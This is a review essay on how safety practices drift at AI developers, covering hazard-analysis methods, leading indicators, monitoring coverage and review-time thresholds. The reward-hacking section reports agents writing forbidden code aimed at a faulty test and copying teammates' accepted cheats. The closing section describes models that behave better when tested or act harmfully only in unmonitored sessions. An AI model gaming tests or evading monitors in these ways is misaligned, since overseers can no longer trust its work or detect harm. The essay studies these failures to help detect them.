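The patterns are hypotheses. Analysts are meant to use FRAM by observing how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues relied on public documents that describe how work is supposed to happen. A language model helped them identify the couplings and suggest patterns. They dropped two early candidates, including one about leaking information through side effects, which proved unrealistic given the company's assumed safeguards. They say confirming correlated drift would require operational data over time, which only developers have. They also had to depart from standard FRAM, in which technology varies little,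 because an AI agent can vary a great deal. The method assumes that everyone is doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that deliberately adapts to avoid its monitors.

### Relying on the model

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues arrived at a similar concern through a review of an argument published by DeepMind. It argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the argument for three months. Part of their work was to identify ways a model used inside the company could lead to severe harm, and one of these does not require scheming.

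In this pathway, teams first use the model for low-risk work such as unit tests and documentation. It does well, so they give it harder tasks and check it less. The model goes from working like a supervised junior engineer to working like a senior engineer with broad freedom, and eventually writes most of the new software. By then, staff may no longer understand their systems well enough to notice when something goes wrong. The company has lost control in practice, even if the model is trying to help.

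The reviewers call this "highly plausible" where oversight is weak. They base that judgement on the history of other industries, where drift is well documented even in organisations with decades of safety experience. They did not observe drift at DeepMind and had little contact with the company. Their agreement with Carlucci and colleagues is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Sean Fillingham and James Walpole worked on both papers.

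The review gives a more concrete example of a safeguard going out of date. DeepMind's argument was meant to cover a model's immediate successors for four months, but that limit was not tied to anything measurable. Meanwhile, the company would be working to improve planning and awareness of context, because customers want them, and these abilities are close to the ones the argument depended on the model lacking. The model can therefore change while the document describing it stays the same. The reviewers warn that even a well-built safety case "degrades silently" without a process for updating it.

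### Agents that copy one another

There is better evidence on whether AI agents fail independently. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one faulty test rejected correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. An agent could pass only by writing code aimed at the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

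In the main team experiments, agents could open a record of what their teammates had submitted and whether it had been accepted. The results below are mostly for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| An empty team record and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
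| A teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The statement about acceptance had an effect by itself. When Vaid gave it to single agents with nothing else to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and no such statement. Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission and often gave it as their reason. But a teammate's cheat also shows how to pass the test, which may explain why cheats spread even after a reviewer had rejected them. The reviewer approved only 1 cheat in 172, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the record cheated.

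Given these results, the assumption of independence looks badly wrong for such teams. If each of four agents independently had a 7 per cent chance of cheating, all four would cheat about once in 42,000 attempts. If the first agent has a 7 per cent chance and each of the other three has a 94 per cent chance because they have seen an accepted cheat, all four cheat about once in 17 attempts. This rough calculation combines two experiments, but the difference is too large to depend on the details.

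The effect also depends on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. It was the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A company therefore can't assume that a model will behave the same way in different settings.

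Warnings from honest agents worked rather like Rasmussen's safety campaigns. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning the number fell to 12, and after two it fell to 2. But warnings were much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, when 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The experiments are less informative about drift over months. The agents broke an explicit rule, whereas drift can happen without anyone breaking one, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most cases. It is also unclear how long the cheating lasts. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 per cent of agents cheated on a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only written notes, 39 per cent cheated, close to that baseline. In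 networks of 256 agents, where each could see six neighbours' work, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

Vaid observed released models copying each other's accepted work within a few rounds. It is a reasonable inference that something similar happens as agents build on a company's codebase for a year, as in codebase saturation, because a codebase is also a record of accepted work and doesn't disappear when a conversation ends.

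### A framework that changed

Policies meant to prevent drift can also drift. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy often enough for outsiders to compare versions. The company lists version 2.2 as taking effect in May 2025 and version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, followed by three smaller revisions by the end of May 2026.

The biggest change in version 3.0 was a looser commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. The new version also includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and provisions for a safety roadmap and outside review of the company's risk reports.

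The main reason to call this drift is the competitive pressure behind it. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. This resembles Rasmussen's account of how competition pushes work toward the safety boundary. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. In the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalls Anthropic employees saying that the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. The commenter calls the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive".

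Anthropic presents the new version as the result of more than two years' experience. It says it kept what had worked, improved what had not, and added measures to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. This deserves some weight, because a company that could never revise a safety policy would be stuck with its first guesses. The change was also public and deliberate, unlike the unnoticed decay that Rasmussen describes. At Bhopal, the people living near the plant had no published notice that the alarm threshold had moved.

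A publicly announced change can still be drift. Marais and Leveson describe a loop in which outside pressure leads an organisation to lower its safety goals, and each reduction makes the next one easier. They add that the organisation may sincerely regard the new goals as an improvement. So we would expect an announcement to praise the new policy whether or not the change is drift.

The published texts and reports show that Anthropic loosened its commitment to stop and added new ways for outsiders to examine its decisions. Whether the company now accepts more risk has to be inferred, because a policy can loosen while the safeguards behind it get stronger, or tighten while they weaken.

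The two readings are compatible, because choices that are each sensible can be dangerous in combination, as at Zeebrugge. One developer may be right that pausing alone would achieve little, and its competitors may reason the same way. Semafor reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind doubted that any single company could slow down without action from regulators. If so, each company's own circumstances could justify its revisions while the whole industry moved closer to the boundary.

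## How could drift be detected before an accident?

When accidents are rare, counting them is a poor way to tell whether an operation is becoming less safe. Suppose that an AI developer has run its coding agents for *n* days without a serious accident, and that the chance of one is the same small number *p* every day. The chance of *n* days without an accident is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−*np*). If *np* were above 3, the chance of such a record would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as an approximate upper limit on the daily risk, with 95 per cent confidence.

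After 1,000 days (nearly three years) without an accident, the upper limit on the daily risk of one is 0.3 per cent, or about one accident a year. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to show it.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays the same, but drift changes it. If the daily risk rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, an accident would still take 1,000 days on average, and the developer would probably replace the model several times before then. Near misses give an earlier warning, but usually only after at least one safeguard has failed. Safety engineers therefore also look for *leading indicators*, measurements that show rising risk before a loss occurs.

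### Checking assumptions

Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes starting from the assumptions on which a system's safety rests and watching for signs that one of them no longer holds. Collecting more data does not necessarily help. Leveson notes that NASA was collecting 600 measurements a month on the space shuttle programme just before it lost Columbia, and that none of them helped predict the accident.

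The first step is to list those assumptions. Some are about the design, such as that the engineers' models were right. Others are that people operate and maintain the system as the designers expected, and that later changes have not made earlier assumptions false. STPA is a good source of assumptions, because every safeguard an analyst recommends rests on the assumption that somebody will use it properly.

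The analyst then asks whether each assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life. Leveson prefers this to estimating the probability of failure because such estimates can be badly wrong. For the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, the assumed rate was one event in 10 million flight hours, but two occurred in the first 52,000.

Each vulnerable assumption gets an indicator, a schedule for checking it, and a threshold that triggers action. It also needs an owner, who may have to be independent of the managers whose deadlines are at stake. The organisation plans its response in advance, because people under pressure tend to explain away bad news. At Bhopal, an audit had identified many of the plant's faults two years before the accident, but Union Carbide did not make sure anyone fixed them.

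The 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, shows how simple some of these checks can be. Aircraft carried a system that warned pilots of an approaching aircraft and told them to climb or descend. Its designers assumed that pilots would obey it even if a controller told them to do the opposite, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. Leveson reports that the control centre had been operating at night with fewer than two controllers on duty for some time. The airline had also gone a long time without giving the expected training, and apparently nobody was making sure that it did. An inspector could have found both problems by reading a staff roster and a training syllabus.

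Indicators can also reveal when people are likely to start bypassing a safeguard. After the Columbia accident, NASA set up an independent authority to approve technical decisions. Leveson suggests tracking how long its approvals take, because engineers who wait too long may begin to work around it. Thomas and Malmquist, in *A Systems Engineering Approach to Safety Performance Indicators and Accident Causality*, give an example from aircraft maintenance. Technicians are supposed to override a certain warning only when the parts catalogue is out of date, so an airline can compare the number of overrides with the number of updates.

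Leveson also describes a trial at a drinking-water plant, where analysts used an extension of STPA to identify 43 warning signs. The staff already used six of them, and managers added 14 to the plant's safety system. The trial is good evidence that a structured search finds signs that experienced staff have overlooked, but it did not test whether those signs predict accidents.

### Five indicators for an AI developer

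Carlucci and colleagues recommend that frontier developers track operational measurements, including monitoring coverage, the delay between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of permission exceptions. The table applies Leveson's steps to these measurements and to monitors that a new model has made outdated. The thresholds, owners and responses are illustrative.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Owner | Planned response |
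|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have time to understand each change | Reviewer hours divided by all changes | Under 20 minutes | Head of code review | Hold low-priority changes |
| Staff can stop an agent before it does serious damage | Delay from alert to intervention | Over 2 minutes | Safety team | Slow the agents or hold their outputs |
| Monitors cover the agents' work | Share of sessions monitored | Under 99.9% | Monitoring team | Remove write access from unmonitored agents |
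| Agents have only the permissions they need | Age of each exception | Over 30 days | Security team | End the exception unless someone justifies it again |
| Monitors suit the current model | Time since recalibration | Over 90 days, or any new model | Monitoring team | Restrict the model to low-risk tasks |

The two-minute limit comes from the earlier example of an agent that acts every ten seconds. A faster agent would need a shorter limit. The last row includes what Leveson calls a *signpost*, a foreseeable change that triggers a planned response. The company knows when it will introduce a new model, so it can respond before the monitors start missing things.

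A constant coverage percentage can hide growth in the number of unmonitored sessions. A developer that monitors 99.9 per cent of a million sessions misses 1,000. If the number of sessions grows tenfold and coverage stays the same, it misses 10,000, and those may all belong to one team whose tools don't connect to the monitor. The owner should therefore also look at the number of unmonitored sessions and where they come from.

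*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how much of their research AI does and how often people intervene. Neither company has proposed a threshold for these measurements that would trigger limits on the work. Without one, staff can watch the figures worsen for months and never have to act.

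### Review time, worked through

Suppose that a developer has 500 code changes a week and 250 hours of reviewers' time, so each change gets 30 minutes. If the number of changes grows by 10 per cent a month and the reviewers' hours stay the same, the time available after *t* months is 30 / 1.1ᵗ minutes. It falls below 20 minutes when 1.1ᵗ exceeds 1.5:

*t* = ln 1.5 / ln 1.1 ≈ 4.25 months

The developer therefore crosses the threshold in just over four months, when it has about 750 changes a week. Nobody has decided to review less carefully, and the drop in review time looks small in any single month. In the first month, review time per change falls by less than three minutes.

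A threshold also has to allow for how long the response takes. Holding back low-priority changes takes effect at once, but hiring and training reviewers might take two months, during which the time per change would keep falling. To stay above 20 minutes, the developer would have to start hiring when the time per change fell to about 24 minutes (20 × 1.1²), a little over two months from the start.

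Using an AI reviewer can add to people's work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) examined software projects on GitHub that adopted an automated reviewer. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10 per cent more changes, partly because contributors initially submitted more. A developer that used an AI reviewer would need to check whether its human reviewers gained time.

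The 20-minute threshold also needs a justification. One way to test it would be to plant known faults in a sample of changes and measure what share reviewers catch when they have 30, 20 or 10 minutes. If the share drops sharply below 20 minutes, the threshold is in the right place. The test would also show whether reviewers use the time they have, whereas the indicator measures only the hours available.

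### Twice the code, no more reversals

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company where the volume of code grew this fast. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer merged. The researchers analysed the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

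| Measurement | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly changes per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a change | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Changes with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Changes with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. Yet the share of changes that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature over the next two weeks.

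The reassuring interpretation is that the lost human review had contributed little, or that automated review made up for it. This is plausible, since engineers usually notice quickly when a change breaks something important. He and colleagues reasonably treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The revert rate is a late indicator of weaker review, because somebody has to notice a fault before reverting it. A security weakness may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, and code that nobody understands causes trouble only when somebody has to change it. He et al. acknowledge that the revert rate does not capture defects, incidents or poor maintainability.

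Growth in the number of changes also lowers the revert share. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all changes per developer rose 1.8-fold. If people revert bad changes after a delay, growth lowers the share further. For example, if volume grows by 10 per cent a month and a typical revert comes three months after the original change, this month's reverts undo changes from a month that had a quarter fewer changes. A flat revert share would then hide a one-third increase in the rate of bad changes. Most reverts probably come sooner, so the real distortion is likely to be smaller.

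The data therefore don't show whether the company became less safe. Human review clearly weakened, which is what a leading indicator should detect, but nobody knows how many faults the missing reviews would have caught. The company could find out by asking experts to examine a random sample of the changes that no person had reviewed.

The case also shows that the review-time indicator can improve while oversight gets worse. In the worked example, each of 750 changes gets 20 minutes. If reviewers stop looking at a third of them, the other 500 get 30 minutes each, and the average time per *reviewed* change returns to its original level. The developer should therefore include every change in the average and also track the share that people review.

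The share of changes that people review can also mislead on its own. Bodkin and colleagues analysed open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80 per cent of ordinary contributors' changes with no detectable AI use, as they had in early 2024. But by June 2026, reviewers' comments per line had fallen to 46 per cent of their earlier level on those changes, and to 36 per cent on changes with detectable AI use. Fewer comments could mean cleaner code, and Bodkin and colleagues caution that neither stable nor falling figures prove how well people understand their work.

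They propose testing that understanding directly through *comprehension audits*, in which auditors choose a piece of research work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they can. The number of audits needed is calculated in the same way as the number of quiet days. If staff don't adequately understand a quarter of the work, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5 per cent, the same chance requires 90 audits. A small number of audits would therefore probably reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but could easily miss its early stages. No frontier developer has yet tried comprehension audits.

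### When the limit moves

An indicator can move closer to its threshold, and managers can also move the threshold. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, Krasnovsky (2026) proposes a way to measure both changes in software, as a step toward quantifying Rasmussen's safety boundary.

One set of experiments used a demonstration application that tried again when a request failed. Retries can rescue a request, but they also add work for the system, so engineers limit them. If *r* is the share of attempts that are retries and *ρ* is the limit, the safety margin is *m = ρ − r*. Any change in the margin then has two parts:

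Δ*m* = Δ*ρ* − Δ*r*

In two of the test runs, retries made up 16.7 per cent of attempts at one type of request, and the limit was 50 per cent. The share had just risen in one run and fallen in the other, but a dashboard that displayed only the current figure would have shown the same status for both. When Krasnovsky recalculated the margin with a limit of 20 per cent, it shrank from 33.3 percentage points to 3.3, although the software's behaviour had not changed.

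The same calculation can expose drift at an AI developer. Suppose that review time falls from 24 minutes to 19, and managers lower the threshold from 20 minutes to 15 because 20 has become "unrealistic". The margin is still four minutes, so a chart of the margin would be flat. Charting review time and the threshold separately would show that each had fallen by five minutes. Much the same thing happened to the temperature alarm at Bhopal.

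Measurements also have to keep their meaning when the system changes. In tests, Krasnovsky split, merged and replaced software components while counting retries. A program that kept its original list of components gave a fully correct result in 80 of 362 assessments. A version that tracked the changes was correct in 304 and gave no result in the other 58. A developer could have the same problem as the first program if it compared this year's figures with last year's after reorganising its teams or changing what counts as one "session".

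The work is preliminary. Krasnovsky used scripted faults, chose the limits administratively, and did not show that crossing them makes a service fail. The method also leaves out the organisational pressures that cause drift. It measures the distance to limits set by engineers, which may differ from Rasmussen's boundary.

### Updating a safety case from operating data

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, go a step further by connecting such measurements to an estimate of accident risk. Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway using a camera and machine learning. One safeguard switches off the vision system if the aircraft strays too far from the centre line. In 32 tests before deployment it worked 24 times, so the safety case gives it a reliability of 75 per cent. (Denney and Pai invented the numbers to illustrate the method.)

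The operators then let the aircraft stray further before the safeguard acts, because this gets aircraft off the runway faster. Over the next ten uses, the safeguard fails four times by the original standard. Adding the new results to the old gives 30 successes in 42 attempts, or 71 per cent. Denney and Pai also update their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see. With both updates, the estimated chance that the aircraft will run off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000.

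The risk is now 1.49 times the approved level, but it is still in the "low" category of the risk matrix, so a manager who looked only at the category would see no change. If the operators also delay the emergency braking, the risk reaches about 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the original estimate and above the approved level, even if no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai therefore recommend plotting the ratio and watching its trend.

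The method works only if the definition of a failure stays the same when people relax the safeguard. If the operators counted failures by their new, looser standard, some of the four might no longer count and reliability might appear to improve. Similarly, a developer that extends its limit for stopping an agent from two minutes to ten should keep counting every stop that takes longer than two minutes as a failure.

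AI developers can copy only part of this method. They can track how often each safeguard works, but as Carlucci and colleagues found when they considered estimating the probability of a catastrophe, there is no accepted model for calculating it from those figures. Small samples also make drift hard to detect. If the aircraft's safeguard were still 75 per cent reliable, it would have about a 22 per cent chance of failing at least four times out of ten. Four failures therefore justify a closer look but are weak evidence of drift by themselves.

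### Planned relaxation in Utah

Loosening a safeguard isn't always drift. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that a physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check only a weekly sample.

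The steep decline in physician review in Utah resembles the one at the software company, but the Utah company and the state agreed on the stages beforehand. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) permits the service only as the company's proposal describes it, incorporates a safety protocol, and runs for twelve months. Drift would begin if physicians became busy and quietly halved the weekly sample, or if the company used the same light review for riskier medicines.

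To tell planned relaxation from drift, a developer has to record who decided to relax a control, when, and on what evidence. A permission exception with a named approver and an end date is planned. If the same exception is still in force a year later because nobody looked at it, it has become drift. He and colleagues similarly advise companies to decide in advance which code changes can go without a human reviewer, and then to monitor the code that people no longer read.

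A planned relaxation can still be unwise. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 patients, the serious error rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After 500 patients without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent, if the later reviews are as thorough as the first. This may be acceptable for mild skin treatments, where a doctor can usually correct a mistake, but it would be far too high for an AI agent whose errors could be catastrophic. Patient counts also measure experience rather than performance, so a sound plan includes a rule for returning to closer review if the results are bad.

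### False alarms and gamed numbers

Indicators can fail because people stop believing them after too many false alarms. If each of NASA's 600 monthly measurements had a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, managers would have had six false alarms a month to investigate. With a shorter list of five indicators, each checked weekly with a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a developer would expect about five false alarms a year. If it acted only when an indicator crossed its threshold two weeks running, it would expect about one false alarm every ten years, assuming the weeks were independent. However, it would respond to real problems a week later.

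This trade-off appeared in a second experiment by Krasnovsky, which compared two methods of detecting a gradual shift in how software components shared processing power. One method detected the shift about 50 seconds sooner on average, but it raised false alarms in 9 of 250 control runs, compared with 6 for the other. When Krasnovsky raised the faster method's threshold so that it also had 6, its lead shrank to about 39 seconds.

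Developers can make false alarms less disruptive by responding in stages. Leveson planned to respond to slower approvals at NASA by investigating the cause, which takes little enough effort to be worth doing on weak evidence. A developer might similarly start by asking why review time had fallen, and hold back changes only if the problem continued. Developers would do better to accept more false alarms when monitoring how long it takes to stop a dangerous agent, because waiting for stronger evidence could do much more harm.

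Gaming is harder to prevent. He and colleagues cite *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Engineers under pressure to keep review time above 20 minutes could combine two changes into one, which doubles the time per change without adding any review time. They could also leave a review open while doing something else.

He et al. looked for signs that developers had split their work into smaller changes to reach the company's goal, but found that changes had become larger, which suggests that people don't always game a target. However, this growth also makes review time per change look better than it is. A 30-minute review of a 61-line change allows only slightly more than half as much time per line as a 30-minute review of a 35-line change.

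A developer can make gaming harder by pairing indicators that are difficult to improve together, such as review time per line and the share of planted faults that reviewers catch. It also helps if nobody's bonus depends on the figures and someone outside the team collects them. Agents should not be able to alter the collection software.

### Public summaries and full data for auditors

Outsiders could use these indicators too, but publishing them in full could help an attacker. A list of permission exceptions shows where an agent has unusual access, and detailed coverage figures show which systems nobody is watching. Carlucci and colleagues therefore propose giving the public redacted or aggregate figures and giving the full data to an auditor, such as a national AI safety institute or an outside firm under contract.

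Averages would be of limited use to the public because they can hide one badly monitored team. A more informative summary would include how often each indicator crossed its threshold, whether the company carried out the planned response, and every change to a threshold with the reason for it. This would let readers notice if a company met its targets mainly by lowering them, without revealing which systems were exposed.

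The auditor would check what the public can't, including whether the definitions had changed. "Monitoring coverage", for instance, could be measured by sessions, individual actions or traffic volume, and a company could choose whichever gave the best figure. If several developers used the same definitions, the auditor could also compare the developers and see whether the whole industry was moving in the same direction.

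Auditors may get access fairly soon, since Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving independent evaluators access similar to that of employees. Carlucci and colleagues note that current regulation does not generally require operational figures of this kind. But a developer could bring them into the yearly Illinois audits by writing the indicators, thresholds and responses into its own framework, which the auditors will have to check.

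## How far can these analyses be trusted?

An auditor who checks a developer's safety indicators still relies on the hazard analysis behind them. If the analysts missed a hazard, the developer probably has no indicator for it. It therefore matters whether methods like STPA find the hazards that cause accidents. Most of the evidence on this comes from outside AI.

### Does STPA find real hazards?

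Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with older techniques, STPA found all the causes the older techniques found and many more, often involving software or situations in which nothing had failed. But they helped to create STPA, and finding more causes doesn't necessarily make an analysis better.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports a fairer test. The experiment compared STPA with failure mode and effects analysis and with fault tree analysis, which works back from an accident to the combinations of faults that could produce it. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner randomly divided 21 engineering and computing students into three groups of seven. The students analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. They worked on paper so that no technique could benefit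 from better software tools.

The three techniques did not differ significantly in how easy they were to understand or use. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements for the software but took these beginners longer. The result supports part of Leveson and Thomas's claim, but the researchers counted requirements and did not test whether any would have prevented an accident.

*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) describes a more direct test, which compares the causes that analysts predicted with the hazards that arose over a system's lifetime. Suppose one method lists 100 scenarios, of which two later happen, and another lists 40, of which five happen. The second method predicted more of what happened, even though it listed fewer scenarios. This comparison still needs care, because engineers may have prevented some scenarios by reading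 the analysis and fixing the problem.

Google's pilot on service reliability came closer to this kind of test, because it compared the findings with real incidents. The estimate that the pilot could have prevented at least four major incidents comes from a 2021 Google document that Mylius cites. John Thomas, one of the document's two authors, also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*. The cause of an outage is also easier to recognise once you know the outage happened.

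Google's engineers describe the wider programme in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, published by the computing association USENIX in December 2024. They report finding hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis, and fixing problems before they caused outages. They do not report how many of those scenarios would have led to an outage, or how many outages the analyses failed to predict.

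The main example is a 2021 outage. An automated program reduced the computing resources reserved for services that seemed not to need them. The figure it received for one critical service was far too low, so it scheduled a cut. The program waited several weeks so that somebody could object, but it notified nobody, and the cut caused a significant outage. Engineers had paid close attention to how the program made its decisions but much less to the information it received. STPA would have led them to examine both.

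Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes an STPA analysis done before anyone had written the code. Klein, a reliability engineer, spent 90 minutes with the developers of a planned system for adding road closures to Google Maps, and they found about three gaps in the design. In one, the software looked for new closures by comparing each list with the previous list rather than with the map. If it failed to add a closure the first time, the next two lists would match and the closure would never appear. Colleagues had already approved this design. The flaw was real, but one case can't show how often STPA succeeds.

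The evidence for AI is much thinner. Carlucci et al. and Mylius analysed reconstructed or hypothetical companies, so neither could confirm that a hazard exists at a real developer. The output of road-closure software is also clearly right or wrong, whereas staff may disagree about whether an AI agent has done its task well. And the evidence from Google and the students supports only STPA, not STECA or FRAM, the other two methods that Carlucci et al. used.

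### Different analysts, different maps

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw a different control structure and list different hazards. Their analysis and Mylius's, which both concern an AI agent working inside a developer, give some idea of the variation. Carlucci and colleagues drew three controllers and listed eight hazards, while Mylius listed 18 hazards and 14 people, teams and systems. Each analysis has six losses to the company, but only Carlucci and colleagues included the loss of human control, and only Mylius included lost research productivity. Some of the difference is reasonable, since Mylius was mainly interested in leaks of confidential code.

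Learning to choose the right level of detail takes time. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, recalls that this was a major difficulty in a two-day workshop. Later courses covered the whole method, but most attendees did not go on to analyse their own systems. An AI developer would probably need experienced analysts as well as the handbook.

The usual reply is that STPA makes judgements visible. A reviewer can see which losses the analysts chose and trace each scenario back to those losses, which is much harder with notes from a brainstorming session. This is an advantage only if somebody reviews the analysis.

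A developer could also use the disagreement to estimate how many hazards have been missed, by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards, so it may have found about half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 60. The two teams found 50 between them, so about ten are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, because both teams will find the obvious hazards and may miss the obscure ones.

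### Machine-written scenarios and official descriptions

Carlucci and colleagues generated their scenarios with a language model. Two teams using the same model would not be truly independent, because it could skew both lists of scenarios in the same way. Mylius is more optimistic, arguing that STPA divides the work into small, documented steps, which makes a model's contribution easier to check than in an open-ended analysis. Such checks help people find bad entries but not notice missing ones, which are the more serious problem in a hazard analysis. Mylius also cites Graydon and Lehman, who concluded that using language models in safety arguments should be considered experimental until research shows that it works.

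Another weakness is that public documents describe work as managers planned it. Carlucci and colleagues worried that such documents would contain too little detail to analyse, but found enough for a plausible control structure and meaningful hazards. This reasonably answers the concern about the structure, but is less convincing for questions about behaviour, such as whether reviewers really read the code.

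A Dutch case shows how far actual work can differ from the plan. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied Avola, a program that advises a city's caseworkers on who is eligible for welfare benefits. In its public register of algorithms, the city stresses that caseworkers make the final decision. A participant in the study pointed out that the register cannot show the conditions in which they decide. A caseworker may be short of time and may have to justify any disagreement with Avola in writing to quality assurance staff, which makes agreeing with the software much easier.

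### Long lists without priorities

Carlucci and colleagues did not rank the hazards they listed. This is honest, but it makes the list less useful to a manager who can fix only some of them, and it leaves others with the hardest decision, which is choosing the hazards to fix.

Klein's team at Google also avoids probabilities, which are hard to estimate without many past cases. It ranks scenarios by how many ways each could happen and, more importantly, by how much each would cost to prevent. Snover, Klein's colleague, says this differs from the approach taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where STPA originated. Analysts there are expected to resolve every scenario, as they would for a nuclear plant.

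Google's approach is practical, but it has two drawbacks for frontier AI. The number of ways a scenario can happen depends partly on how finely the analyst divides them. And if cheap fixes always come first, an expensive fix for a catastrophic hazard could wait indefinitely. Mylius suggests starting with the losses that people most want to prevent and examining only the control actions that could lead to them. This keeps severity in the ranking without requiring a probability, although somebody still has to decide which losses matter most.

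### Who should draw the map?

De Troya and colleagues tested whether outsiders could improve a map of Avola. Eight people took part: four from the municipality, two from civil society organisations, and two who worked for municipal ombudsmen, the public mediators who handle complaints about the city. Six of them joined the mapping workshops. Each received a draft based mainly on the public register and added what seemed missing. The researchers combined the six maps and used the result in an STPA.

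People's additions reflected their jobs. Municipal staff added the politicians who commission and approve such systems. Staff from civil society organisations added complaint routes, including the courts and the data protection authority, and asked what happened to Avola's incident reports. Ombudsman staff contributed the least. One observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

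The researchers identified hazards that the register alone would not have revealed. For example, the city might handle each complaint separately and never notice that many came from the same error. An internal assessment of Avola's effects on people's rights gave no error rate, describing errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Without an error rate, a citizen, an ombudsman or a court would struggle to show that a wrong decision was part of a pattern.

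It is hard to tell how much the mapping workshops contributed, because the researchers had also interviewed staff and read internal documents. The workshops also included no caseworkers or benefit claimants, the two groups that deal most directly with Avola's decisions. The ombudsman staff's doubts also matter, because a control structure shows who can correct a decision but not what it is like to wait months without income for the correction.

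Frontier developers have reason to try something similar. Carlucci and colleagues chose only losses to the company, and a developer's own staff would probably choose much the same ones. A nurse who uses an AI record-keeping system, or someone targeted by a deepfake, might start from different losses. Outsiders could name the harms they want the company to prevent without seeing confidential monitoring details.

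### When the process anticipates its controllers

The analogy with chemical plants is weakest when it comes to testing. A capable AI model might behave better if it recognised that somebody was testing it, whereas an inspection doesn't change how solvent in a tank behaves.

FRAM depends on the analogy more than STPA does, because it assumes that everyone is doing their best. Under that assumption, faults occur more or less at random with respect to the safeguards. If a developer monitors 99.9 per cent of its agents' sessions and harmful actions are spread randomly among them, the monitor records about 999 of every 1,000 harmful actions. But if a model could tell which sessions were unmonitored and acted harmfully only in those, the monitor would record none, even with the same 99.9 per cent coverage.

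Leading indicators have the same problem, because a long period without warning signs could mean that a model is safe or that it is hiding what it does. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

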